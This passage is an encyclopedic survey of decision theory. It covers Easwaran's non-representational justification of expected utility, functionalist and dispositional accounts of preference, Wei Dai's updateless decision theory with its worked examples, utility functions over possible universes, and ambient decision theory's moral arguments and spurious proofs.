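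The argument supports preferences in general better than it supports utility functions. Its second premise makes an exception for theories we have independent reasons to doubt, and the Allais choices are a reason to doubt that people maximise expected utility. Dietrich and List can reply that psychological theories that compete with expected utility also contain something like preferences. But those theories don't all combine utilities with probabilities in the same way, so their agreement about preferences is not evidence for the particular numbers that expected utility theory assigns.

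### From given utilities to a ranking of acts

If utilities exist before preferences, we need a reason to rank acts by a weighted average of them. We don't need one on the summary view, because there we choose the utilities so that the averages match the preferences. A traditional reason is that, over enough independent choices, an agent's total utility will very probably be close to the sum of the expected utilities.

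Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, finds this answer inadequate. A good series of choices can include bad ones, so the merits of the series don't justify each choice in it. And any finite series can turn out well or badly by luck, so we would still need a reason to prefer a high probability of doing well over something like a guarantee of avoiding the worst outcome.

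Easwaran instead starts from the agent's probabilities and the differences in value between outcomes, and asks which preferences the agent ought to have. He takes the probabilities from arguments that don't depend on a general theory of preference. For example, James Joyce proved that, on certain assumptions about how to measure closeness to the truth, degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability are always further from the truth than some alternative that obeys them. Three principles then connect the probabilities and values to acts:

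- Dominance. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, the agent ought to prefer it.
- Swapping. If two acts have the same outcomes in corresponding states, and the correspondence preserves probabilities, the agent ought to be indifferent between them. For example, it makes no difference whether a prize depends on a fair coin landing heads or tails.
- Trade-offs. Suppose one act is better than another by a certain amount in some states, worse by the same amount in an equally probable set of states, and equally good in the rest. The agent ought to be indifferent between them.

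If the agent ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, then the agent ought to prefer A to C. This lets us use dominance indirectly to compare acts when neither dominates the other.

Taking an umbrella, for instance, is better in the rain and worse in dry weather, so dominance alone doesn't determine what the walker should do. To apply the trade-off principle, we can divide the states into equally probable cases. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and someone rolls a six-sided die if it rains and a four-sided die if it doesn't. The walker doesn't care how the roll turns out. There are then six rainy cases and four dry ones, each with a probability of 0.1.

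| Act | Four of the rainy cases | The other two rainy cases | The four dry cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After one trade-off | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| After two more | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first trade-off takes 4 units from each dry case and adds 4 to each of four rainy cases. The next takes 2 units from two of the dry cases and adds 2 to each of the remaining rainy cases, and the last does the same with the other two dry cases. The walker ought to be indifferent to each trade-off, and therefore indifferent between leaving the umbrella and getting 4 in every case. By dominance, the walker ought to prefer 5 in every case to 4 in every case, and so ought to take the umbrella. The expected utility of leaving it is also 4, but none of the principles involves an average.

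Easwaran proves in general that his principles require the agent to prefer whichever of two acts on the same states has the higher expected utility. He assumes that values and probabilities are real numbers, that the outcomes' utilities have upper and lower limits, and that any event with positive probability divides into less probable ones.

They also rank some acts that expected utility can't. In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player gets 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Adding a separate coin toss that gives 3 units for heads and takes away 1 for tails leaves the total infinite. But the trade-off principle lets us move 1.5 units from heads to tails, so that the extra toss gives 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The player then gains either way,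 so ought to prefer the game with the extra toss.

How much the method leaves unranked depends on which principles we use:

- Dominance alone can't compare $20 for certain with an act that pays $10 if a Democrat wins an election and $30 otherwise.
- Dominance and swapping together still can't compare 1 unit for certain with a coin toss for 3 units or nothing.
- Even with trade-offs, the method can't compare any fixed payment with the Pasadena game, whose possible gains and losses add up to different expected values depending on the order in which we add them.
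- If an agent finds a life in the army and a life in the priesthood incomparable, there is no difference in value between them for the method to use.

Easwaran doesn't claim that these last two gaps are permanent. Further principles might fill them, or there might be nothing that the agent ought to prefer.

The argument depends mainly on the trade-off principle, which is also the easiest part to reject. A cautious person might think that moving 4 units from the good cases to the bad ones makes an act better, even when the cases are equally probable. Easwaran acknowledges that his principle conflicts with Buchak's theory of rational choice, which allows such caution. He suggests that defenders of her theory could modify the trade-off principle and keep the rest. So his method gives an explanation of why an agent should maximise expected utility, but it would not persuade someone who already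 defends the Allais choices.

### What makes a utility scale correct?

The umbrella calculation assumes that carrying an umbrella is exactly halfway in value between getting wet and having free hands. On the summary view, the walker's preferences between lotteries settle whether this is correct. A theorist who wants utilities to explain those preferences has to say what else makes it correct. Easwaran leaves this question open, and admits that answering it might eventually lead back to representation theorems.

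One possible answer is that the walker can tell by introspection. People seem to know that they would much rather be dry than wet. But it is hard to imagine the walker noticing that the umbrella's utility is 0.5 rather than 0.45. Introspection is also a way of finding out about an attitude, so something about the attitude would still have to make the report accurate.

Functionalists answer by pointing to the role of the walker's desires. Dietrich and List describe preferences as states that motivate action and beliefs as states that represent the world. On this view, the umbrella would be halfway up the scale if the walker's desires, combined with beliefs about rain, made the walker start taking the umbrella when the probability of rain reached one half.

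This gives a definite scale, but does so by describing the choices the desires would produce. Easwaran recommends treating utility as a feature of the agent's psychology that doesn't depend on preferences between acts. To use the functionalist answer, he would need a role that includes more than producing choices, such as affecting how disappointed the walker is by a soaking.

Another answer is that the correct scale is the one that makes the best sense of the agent as a whole. Buchak traces this idea from Ramsey through the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. The interpreter finds the consistent set of preferences closest to the agent's actual ones, and infers the agent's beliefs and desires from that set. For example, someone pays an extra $200 for a car with a radio, but wouldn't pay $200 to install a radio in a car without one. If the closest consistent set ranks $200 above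 a radio, the interpreter concludes that the buyer values the radio at less than $200 and made a mistake in paying the extra $200.

"Closest" is hard to define. Buchak suggests it could mean changing as few preferences as possible, keeping the values that the agent would endorse when thinking clearly, or fitting other facts about the agent's psychology, such as what the agent says. These standards could favour different scales. The method also represents everyone's desires as consistent, so it needs to be supplemented to describe a person whose desires really conflict. If no consistent set is close, the interpreter has to treat the agent as unintelligible.

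### Interpreting agents and judging them

Buchak calls this the interpretive use of decision theory, and contrasts it with the normative use, which is to judge whether someone's preferences are rational. The interpreter assumes that people maximise expected utility, which is what the normative theorist wants to assess. Buchak argues that the two uses are compatible because the interpreter only needs to assume that people aim to maximise expected utility and roughly succeed, so the normative theorist can still ask where they fall short. A third use is to predict behaviour. Psychologists and economists who use the theory this way mostly replace expected utility with something else when people predictably violate it.

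The interpretive and normative uses also depend on each other. The axioms imply that the car buyer should change something, but they don't specify what. To tell whether the buyer should refuse the $200 radio or come to value radios more, we need to interpret what the buyer wants. The interpreter needs to know how rational people combine beliefs and desires. If it is rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, a refusal to gamble may reflect caution about risk rather than the utilities of the prizes. An interpreter who assumes expected utility would then get those utilities wrong.

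### Dispositions to choose

Some philosophers take a position between treating preferences as attitudes and treating them as summaries of choices. Guala (2012), in *Are preferences for real?*, argued that common-sense realism about preferences tends to collapse into behaviourism. He warned that accepting behaviourism would mean denying that preferences cause actions and cutting economics off from psychology. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, rejects both mentalism and behaviourism, and proposes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and have a causal basis. A glass is fragile because of its structure, even if nobody ever drops it, but fragile objects needn't all have the same structure. Similarly, Ann could be disposed to choose tea over coffee, given what she believes about them, even if tea-lovers don't all share one kind of mechanism. Guala thinks this explains why economists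 are reluctant to say what preferences are.

Thoma's view also covers hypothetical choices, but she makes no claim about what produces them, and Beck counts her as a defender of revealed preference.

The difference matters for explanation. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023) argues that preferences understood as behaviour can causally explain choices, and can do so well when many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Beck replies with a case in which someone interferes with a single choice. Suppose Ann prefers coffee to tea, and so also prefers a lottery ticket for coffee to one for tea. If someone jogs her arm so that she picks up the tea, she will still choose the coffee ticket. Her choice of drink therefore doesn't cause her choice of ticket, and something in Ann causes both. This is a good argument against identifying preferences with particular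 choices, but a weaker one against identifying them with dispositions, because changing Ann's disposition would mean changing whatever produces both choices.

Beck also uses an example from Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An observer who never sees a meeting day could fit a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. This function would match all the observed choices but be wrong about what produces them. But someone who counts hypothetical choices can also reject it, because the drinker would choose tea before a meeting. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, argues more generally that functionalist claims about preferences reduce to claims about how agents are disposed to respond to their circumstances, and that no sharp line separates mentalist from behavioural views on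 whether economists should study psychology.

Theorists still disagree about agents whose dispositions conflict with their feelings. The man who always chooses to get soaked is reliably disposed to do so, and presumably something in him explains why. If preferences are dispositions to choose, he prefers getting wet. A theorist who takes utilities to be attitudes can argue that he doesn't, citing his misery in the rain, his complaints and his envy of people with umbrellas, and will look for another explanation of his choices.

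## Utility assigned to each possible universe

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the starting point of updateless decision theory (UDT), describes an agent that is a computer program with a built-in utility function, which it uses before producing any output. The function assigns utilities to whole universes rather than to outcomes such as a six-egg omelette. Theorists can dispute whether a person's utilities exist apart from the pattern of the person's choices, but there is less room to dispute this for Dai's agent, because a programmer wrote its utilities into it before it made any choices.

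### The agent and its world programs

Dai calls the agent S. Its input X is a string of bits that records all its memories and sensory data, and its output Y is its decision. To work out what S should do, Dai asks what difference it would make if S returned Y rather than some other output.

The choice most directly affects programs that use S as a subroutine, passing it an input and using its answer in later steps. Someone who knows the code of such a program can trace the effects of the answer. But the choice also affects programs that never run S. If a program uses another subroutine that always gives the same answers as S, how that program runs also depends on Y. A weaker relationship is enough, such as a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's answer. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. Similarly, anyone who sees what one working pocket calculator displays for 17 ×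 23 knows what every other working calculator will display, even if its circuits are very different.

Dai treats a physical universe as a program that runs the agent, S, somewhere inside it. A full record of what happens when this "world program" runs is its execution history. Because the agent may not know which program is its own universe, the programmer gives it a list of all the programs it should care about, P1, P2, P3 and so on. The programmer also gives it a utility function, U, which assigns a number to every possible combination of execution histories, one for each program.

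When S receives X, it considers each output it could return, estimates how the world programs would run if it returned that output, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the combinations of histories, E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S answered X with Y.

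S can't work out exactly how each program would run, so it needs probabilities, much as a person does when guessing a distant digit of pi. A being with unlimited powers of deduction wouldn't need them. Dai assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities, but doesn't explain how it would work. McAllister points out that the intuition doesn't need complete access to the world programs' code, as long as it can estimate how they respond to S.

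The formula also assumes that maximising expected utility is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Dai called this a "temporary placeholder" until someone solved that problem. According to LessWrong, nobody has yet properly formalised logical uncertainty, and much UDT research is about it.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example is a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being who is good at predicting what agents do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $100.

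In Dai's version the agent starts with a balance of $100, and its utility in each universe is its final balance there. If Omega's predictions are always right, the results are:

| Answer to "heads" | Balance after heads (weight 0.5) | Balance after tails (weight 0.5) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

S therefore pays. An agent that conditioned on heads would discard the tails column, compare 0 with 100, and refuse. According to LessWrong, the two most common decision theories also recommend refusing, although both would have recommended agreeing to pay if the agent had considered the matter early enough. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they are evidence for. Agents following either theory may still pay if they think they could be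 the simulation Omega is using to make the prediction.

Omega doesn't have to be very accurate. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying then has an expected utility of

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a,

and refusing has an expected utility of

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b.

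S should pay whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01. S should therefore pay even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time whether S pays or refuses, since paying scores 2,600 and refusing scores 2,550.

The calculation assumes the two weights and doesn't explain why an agent that has seen the coin land heads should still care about what happens after tails.

### Learning without updating

An agent can learn without discarding any possibility. The umbrella walker's best policy, for example, made full use of the forecast without conditioning on it. Dai's second example shows why this works. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw S states the probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The ten balls can come out in 10!, or 3,628,800,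 orders, and S gives them all equal weight.

Suppose the first ball is red, and let q be the answer S gives next. S gives this answer only in the half of the orders that begin with a red ball. The orders that begin with a white ball contribute the same amount to the average score whatever q is, so S can ignore them. Among the orders that begin with red, the second ball is also red in 4/9 of them. The part of the average that depends on q is therefore

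1/2 × (4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)),

which is highest when q is 4/9. An agent that conditioned on the red ball would reach the same answer, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. Conditioning would also have removed the factor of 1/2, but this factor has no effect on which q is best.

S can ignore the white-first orders because nothing in them depends on its answer to "red". In counterfactual mugging, S can't ignore the tails program, because that program contains Omega's prediction of how S would answer the input "heads", even though it never gives S that input.

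### Scoring universes separately or together

In both examples, S scores each universe separately and then adds up the scores using fixed weights. cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, describes the whole theory in this way. The agent starts with a weight for each possible universe and never changes it. It has a utility function over what happens "in each individual universe". Faced with a decision, it finds all its copies that face the same decision, and chooses whatever logically implies the highest total of utility multiplied by weight. In symbols,

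U(E1, E2, …) = w1 × u(E1) + w2 × u(E2) + …,

where w1 is the weight of P1, and u scores a single execution history. The weights may be probabilities, but another reading, which Dai listed in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, is that they measure how much the agent cares about each universe.

Dai's own formulation is more general. An agent's utility function takes the per-universe form if its preferences about what happens in one program are independent of what happens in the others. Otherwise, the agent needs a single utility function for the whole combination of histories.

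Suppose an agent cares about how many bars of chocolate it gets in universes P1 and P2. If it gets *a* bars in P1 and *b* in P2 and cares about the total, an extra bar is worth the same in either universe. The total equals 2 × (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*), so we could describe this agent as wanting chocolate and thinking that the two universes are equally probable. If it cares about the product *a* × *b* instead, an extra bar in P1 adds three units of utility when there are three bars in P2 and none when there are no bars in P2, which no fixed pair of weights for the two universes can reproduce.

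Taking logarithms gets around the difficulty only when the agent is certain how the programs will run. Since log(a × b) = log a + log b, ranking combinations by the product of the two amounts gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, which has the per-universe form, as long as there is some chocolate in both universes. The agent is not certain if, for example, the amounts depend on whether some distant digit of pi is odd, and its mathematical intuition gives this a probability of one half.

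| Option | Bars in P1 and P2 if the digit is odd | Bars in P1 and P2 if it is even | Expected total | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 |

With either option, each universe has a 50% chance of three bars and a 50% chance of one. An agent with a per-universe utility function must therefore be indifferent between A and B, whatever its weights are and however much it likes chocolate. The agent that maximises the expected product prefers A, because it cares about how the amounts in the two universes are correlated.

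An agent like this still uses probabilities, but only for mathematical questions such as the digit of pi. It may have no numbers we could interpret as the probability of being in P1 rather than P2. The per-universe form is therefore a substantial assumption about what an agent wants, though easy to overlook because the usual examples all satisfy it.

### From outputs to policies

Dai later noticed that an agent choosing each output separately can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. Someone also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ.

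Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent believes it would have chosen $10 after tails. Choosing $20 would then get it nothing, so it chooses $10. Likewise, if the coin lands tails and the agent believes it would have chosen $10 after heads, it chooses $10. Each choice is the best response to the other, although choosing $20 both times would have earned twice as much.

The revised theory, UDT1.1, scores whole policies. In McAllister's statement of it, the expected utility of a policy f is

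EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent followed f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, by a calculation that doesn't depend on its input. When it receives X, it returns f*(X), the output that f* assigns to X. In LessWrong's example there are four policies. Always choosing $20 earns $20, always choosing $10 earns $10, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so the agent chooses $20 whichever way the coin lands.

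The original version, UDT1, has more difficulty when the two choices have to differ. Suppose Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to say "A" or "B". Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ, and nothing otherwise. If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 will give the same answer as it does, both of its options look worthless. If it thinks that copy 2 will give the opposite answer, both options look equally good, and it may as well say "A". Copy 2 reasons the same way and also says "A", so they get nothing. With UDT1.1, both copies compare the same four policies. Two of these succeed ("A if number 1, B if number 2" and the reverse), and the copies will pick the same one if they break ties the same way.

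A programmer could also make UDT1 succeed here by choosing its mathematical intuition carefully. Copy 1 would have to expect success from saying "A" and failure from saying "B", and copy 2 would have to expect the reverse. These expectations would turn out to be correct, but the programmer would have had to solve the coordination problem first and build the answer into the agent.

Comparing every policy is too slow except in small problems. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations before choosing between two outputs has 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible inputs and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Dai had already described the search over single outputs as a brute-force method chosen for simplicity, and expected a real agent to use a cleverer one.

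Both versions use the same utility function, U in McAllister's notation, which assigns a number to each combination of execution histories. Only M differs, so either version works with or without per-universe utility.

### Finding what we value in an arbitrary universe

In problems about coins and urns, the world program has a variable that records the agent's money or score, but a real universe has no such variable. Dai wanted people to be able to translate their preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, and called doing this faithfully a major open problem. One commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* added that people can use their preferences but can't state them in full, so programmers couldn't just type them in.

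Assigning utilities gets harder as the list of universes grows. Dai suggested that by default an agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, because we can't rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that they all exist physically. A utility function would then have to give sensible scores to universes whose physical laws nobody has thought of. Even for our own universe, we don't know the true physics, and it is hard to see how to detect a human being, or even a paperclip, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program.

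*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a December 2011 post, raised this objection and proposed a way around it. The proposal uses the universal prior, which gives each string of bits the probability that a computer would print it when running a program made of random bits. A particular 400-bit program has probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, and shorter programs are more likely, so strings that short programs can print are more probable. We would pick a string that describes the shape of a paperclip and ask the agent to make that string as probable as possible.

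An agent can influence the universal prior, even though the prior is a fixed mathematical object. The prior depends on what every program prints, and some programs simulate universes that contain the agent. Suppose a 400-bit program simulates our universe and then prints a description of whatever is at a certain place. If the agent's output causes a paperclip to be there, the program prints the paperclip string and adds 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ to that string's probability. The agent would therefore try to make the world look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. Nobody would have to write code that searches for paperclips, because the universal prior already includes every program that could read one out of a simulated world.

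Maximising the probability of one string still fits the per-universe form. Each program is weighted by its probability and has a utility of 1 if it prints the string and 0 if it doesn't. But the same method can also express preferences that don't fit this form. The post's example is an agent that wants a balance between paperclips and staples, and so minimises |P(A) − P(B)|, where P(A) is the probability of a paperclip string and P(B) that of a staple string. Whether this agent wants another paperclip depends on how common paperclips and staples are in all the other universes, so no per-universe utility function describes its preferences. The agent instead has a definition of a single number and must work out how that number depends on its output, much as in ambient decision theory.

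Some readers doubted that the string would pick out the right things. One pointed out that a particle-by-particle description of a memory chip looks nothing like the data stored on it. Another replied that a fairly short program could convert the description into the data. A sceptic answered that finding and interpreting the memory might take more information than specifying the universe and the data together. The sceptic suggested testing this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid, so one could run such a computer for a while and then try to read its memory from the raw cells.

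If the sceptic is right, programs that print the contents of our world in a convenient format are long and have very little weight. This alone wouldn't change the agent's choices, since only the differences its output makes matter. But shorter programs might read the paperclip string out of some arrangement of matter that we wouldn't recognise as a paperclip, and the agent would then prefer to produce that arrangement. The post's author was more worried that the method would work, and that well-meaning people might use it to maximise brain states that correspond to happiness and so lose many other things that humans value.

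### Starting from a familiar world

In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), Vanessa Kosoy, then posting as Squark, begins with a utility function for a world we understand and extends it to all other possible worlds. Her example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants as many gliders as possible, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. The agent counts the gliders at each moment in the region it can influence, and gives later moments less weight.

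To extend this utility function, Kosoy represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, weighted by a version of the universal prior. She then fixes a code that converts each sequence into a history of the grid and back. Most of these histories break the rules of the Game of Life, so the extended function assigns higher utility to histories in which many cells follow the rules and there are gliders among those cells. In a universe with quite different physics, an agent with this function could look for places where something implements the Game of Life and try to produce gliders there.

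Kosoy suggests that a utility function for human values would have a similar form. In place of the Game of Life, it would use the model of the world that people are born with or acquire in early childhood, which is mostly about humans, their emotions and how they interact. The agent would care about anything that a simple enough code translates into this model, including biological humans and simulated brains.

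One reader objected that most of the work would be in defining the code. Kosoy replied that some of the programs that contribute to the prior simulate our physics and print the result in the format the code expects. The agent's choice makes a difference through those programs, so the code doesn't have to recognise gliders in our physics. This is a reasonable answer for gliders, which have an exact definition. For human values, Kosoy's method would remove the need to find people in an unknown physics, but someone would still have to say exactly what a person is and write down the childhood model of the world precisely enough to calculate with it.

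The choice of code also matters. Kosoy calculated that replacing one code with another is equivalent to multiplying the weights by a factor of at most about 2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates between the two codes. She considers this a marginal effect, but the factor can be as large as 10³⁰ if K is 100. In prediction, a poor choice of weights matters less as evidence accumulates, but an agent cannot learn from observation that it has been caring about the wrong universes.

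In *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), Kosoy set out to show how discovering a theory of physics would let an agent approximate the calculation. The weights would still have a strange effect on how the agent treats time. If we delete the beginning of a sequence, the rest is another sequence in the collection, and its weight is lower only by the amount needed to specify where to start. The distant future of one universe is therefore the beginning of another, so an agent whose utility function gives almost no importance to the distant future would still care about it a great deal.

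The agent therefore also cares more about moments that are easy to specify, such as an enormous round number of seconds after the start, than about other moments of roughly the same age. A reader asked why anyone should have such a preference. Kosoy thought that some penalty for remote places was necessary, because otherwise our utility would depend mostly on Boltzmann brains, minds formed by random fluctuations. The reader agreed that some penalty was necessary but saw no strong argument for this one, and suggested that complexity might only limit how much a finite being can care about each part of reality, without determining how much it should.

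## Utility derived from definitions of the action and the payoff

In 2010, cousin_it explained UDT as maximising a weighted sum of per-universe utilities. An anonymous commenter asked him to "unpack" the utility function over each individual universe, but got no reply. The commenter contrasted this function with ambient decision theory's way of "eliciting utility functions from definition of actual utility and actual action".

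In ambient decision theory, the agent derives its utility function by proof before it chooses, without anyone observing any choices. "Eliciting" is therefore a slightly misleading word here, since an economist who elicits Ann's utilities from her choices between drinks needs to see those choices first.

### Newcomb's problem without inputs

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the first box behind. The agent then takes either the second box alone or both boxes. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), by Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, expresses the problem as a program:

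```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program agent() returns 1 for taking only the second box and 2 for taking both, and world() returns the agent's winnings. The first call to agent() represents the prediction and the second represents the choice. Neither program takes an input, so each always returns the same value. The agent has the full code of both and as much computing time as it needs, but it normally can't prove what it will return before it returns it.

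Slepnev's agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U". When the search ends, it returns the action with the highest U it has found. It can prove two such statements without even looking at its own code:

- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

It therefore returns 1 and gets the million.

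The second statement is about an action the agent never takes. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Since agent() returns 1, "if agent() = 2, then world() = 7" is just as true as the statement the agent used. The agent normally can't prove the version with 7, because it would first have to prove that it won't return 2. By returning 1, the agent makes the premise of the other statement, the one about returning 1, true, so it gets the million.

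Nesov (2010) argues in *Controlling Constant Programs* that an agent can control a program even though the program's output is already fixed. The agent usually can't infer whether a statement about its own decision is true, but it can make the statement true. By making "agent() = 1" true, it also determines everything that follows from that statement, including the output of world().

### A world that never mentions the agent

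Slepnev's program doesn't really require proofs. As a reader suggested to Nesov, the agent could replace every call to agent() with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and compare the results. Nesov's second version of the problem shows why this isn't enough in general. The predictor now uses a different program, agent2(), which always returns the same value as agent() but may look nothing like it. Only one line of the world program changes:

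```
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
```

If the agent substitutes only for agent(), the amount in the second box stays fixed at some value b. Taking one box then seems to yield b, and taking both seems to yield b + 1,000, so the agent takes both. But agent2() also returns 2, so the second box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that can prove that agent2() = agent() derives the same two statements as before and gets $1,000,000.

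Nesov concludes that the problem statement shouldn't specify how the payoff depends on the action. In his third version, the world program receives the agent's choice as an explicit input, while the predictor still uses agent2(). The problem is the same, but the explicit input can mislead readers into thinking that the choice affects only which boxes the agent takes. Nesov recommends substituting agent() for the input, ignoring where it was inserted, and working out all the dependences from scratch.

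The world program doesn't have to refer to the agent by name. For example, it might use agent1() for the choice and agent2() for the prediction, while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three return the same value, it decides exactly as before. The agent controls whatever it can draw conclusions about from statements about its decision, and it has to find out what that includes. Nesov calls this kind of control "ambient" because the agent doesn't act from any one location.

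### Preference as a definition

Nesov then generalised the construction from programs to axioms. The agent reasons in a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), extended with two constants, each with its own axioms. A is the action the agent actually takes, and U is the utility it actually gets. In Newcomb's problem, the axioms for A define it as the output of agent(), and those for U define it as the output of world(). U is therefore a single number, whereas in Dai's theory it is a function.

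A "moral argument" is a statement of the form "if A = X, then U = Y", where X is an action the agent knows how to perform, such as "return 1", and Y is a number. "Do A" doesn't qualify as X because the agent doesn't yet know which option A equals. The statement is called "moral" because proving it can justify an action, not because it involves ethics.

Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. A preference normally ranks options, but Nesov's defines a single number that the agent tries to maximize. The definition doesn't have to be a program that eventually stops. In an example from cousin_it, one action pays $5 and another pays $10, and the agent gets an extra $1 in either case if anyone ever proves a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. A program that waited for such a proof might run forever, but axioms can still define the total.

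A utility function, in Nesov's sense, is a function F that meets two conditions:

- The agent proves that F(A) = U.
- For each possible action X, the agent proves that F(X) = Z for some definite number Z.

In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The agent can prove that F(A) = U because A is either 1 or 2, and the two moral arguments give U the right value in each case. The first condition alone would be too weak. A function that assigns U to every action would meet it but wouldn't help the agent choose, because the agent doesn't know the value of U.

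F contains all the moral arguments at once, since if A = X, then U = F(A) = F(X). This is useful when there are too many actions to write a separate proof for each. Suppose an agent can return any whole number up to a million, and can prove from the definitions that U = 100A − A². This one proof gives it F(X) = 100X − X², and it can then use algebra to find that the best number is 50, without returning to the original definition of U.

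Only one function on the possible actions meets these conditions. To see why, suppose F and G both meet them, and F(X) = Z and G(X) = W for some possible action X.

1. If A = X, then U = F(X) = Z.
2. If A = X, then U = G(X) = W.
3. If Z and W are different numbers, U can't equal both, so the agent can prove that A is not X.

F and G must therefore agree on every action that the agent can't rule out, but they may disagree about anything else, such as the value of returning 3 in Newcomb's problem. The agent takes only one action, so what actually happens fixes only one value of F. The other values come from the definitions of A and U.

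### Program or function?

A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* objected to treating a program as a preference. Many programs compute the same function, and an agent with limited time may be able to prove something about one of them but not about another. Two agents could then behave differently even though their preferences seem the same. The commenter thought the function would capture the preference better.

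Nesov replied that a program without inputs defines a constant, not a function, and that how the program defines the constant matters, rather than the constant's value. Newcomb's problem supports him. If the agent takes one box, world() returns 1,000,000, as does a program that consists only of "return 1000000". But an agent with the second program as its preference would prove that both actions lead to 1,000,000, so it would have no reason to take one box rather than two.

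This doesn't fully answer the commenter, who worried about programs that would agree whatever the agent did. Nesov added that a logical theory, instead of a program, could define the constant. The commenter agreed that this would remove much of the arbitrariness, since a theory includes everything that follows from its axioms, however they are written. But an agent that has to stop and act will prove only some of what follows, and the wording of the axioms can affect which part it proves.

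### Spurious proofs

The argument that F is unique assumes that the agent can't rule out any of its possible actions. Suppose it could prove that A = 2 while it still had time to think. It could then also prove "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000,000", since the premise is false. No genuine moral argument has a utility that high, so the agent would return 1, contradicting its own proof. If its theory proves only truths, an agent that always takes the action with the highest proven utility can't prove this early which action it will take.

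An absurd statement can also make a good action look bad, and this is harder to prevent. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes an agent whose search happens to begin with "if A = 1, then U = 0" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000". If the agent stops there, it takes both boxes (A = 2). The first statement is then true because its premise is false, so the agent loses almost a million dollars even though everything it believes is true.

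*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how an agent's knowledge of its own code can produce this result. The agent in its example can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y, where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. Such a proof can exist, although one would not expect it to. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0".

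1. If P is provable, the agent finds the proof, given enough time, and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. The agent's theory can prove steps 1 and 2, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that a theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.

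P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the proof in the first place.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and warns that programmers could run into it by accident. If the world program performs a long calculation before paying out the $10, the genuine proof that the $10 is better has to cover that calculation, so it may be much longer than the spurious proof, which doesn't have to. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious proof first.

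### Playing chicken with the universe

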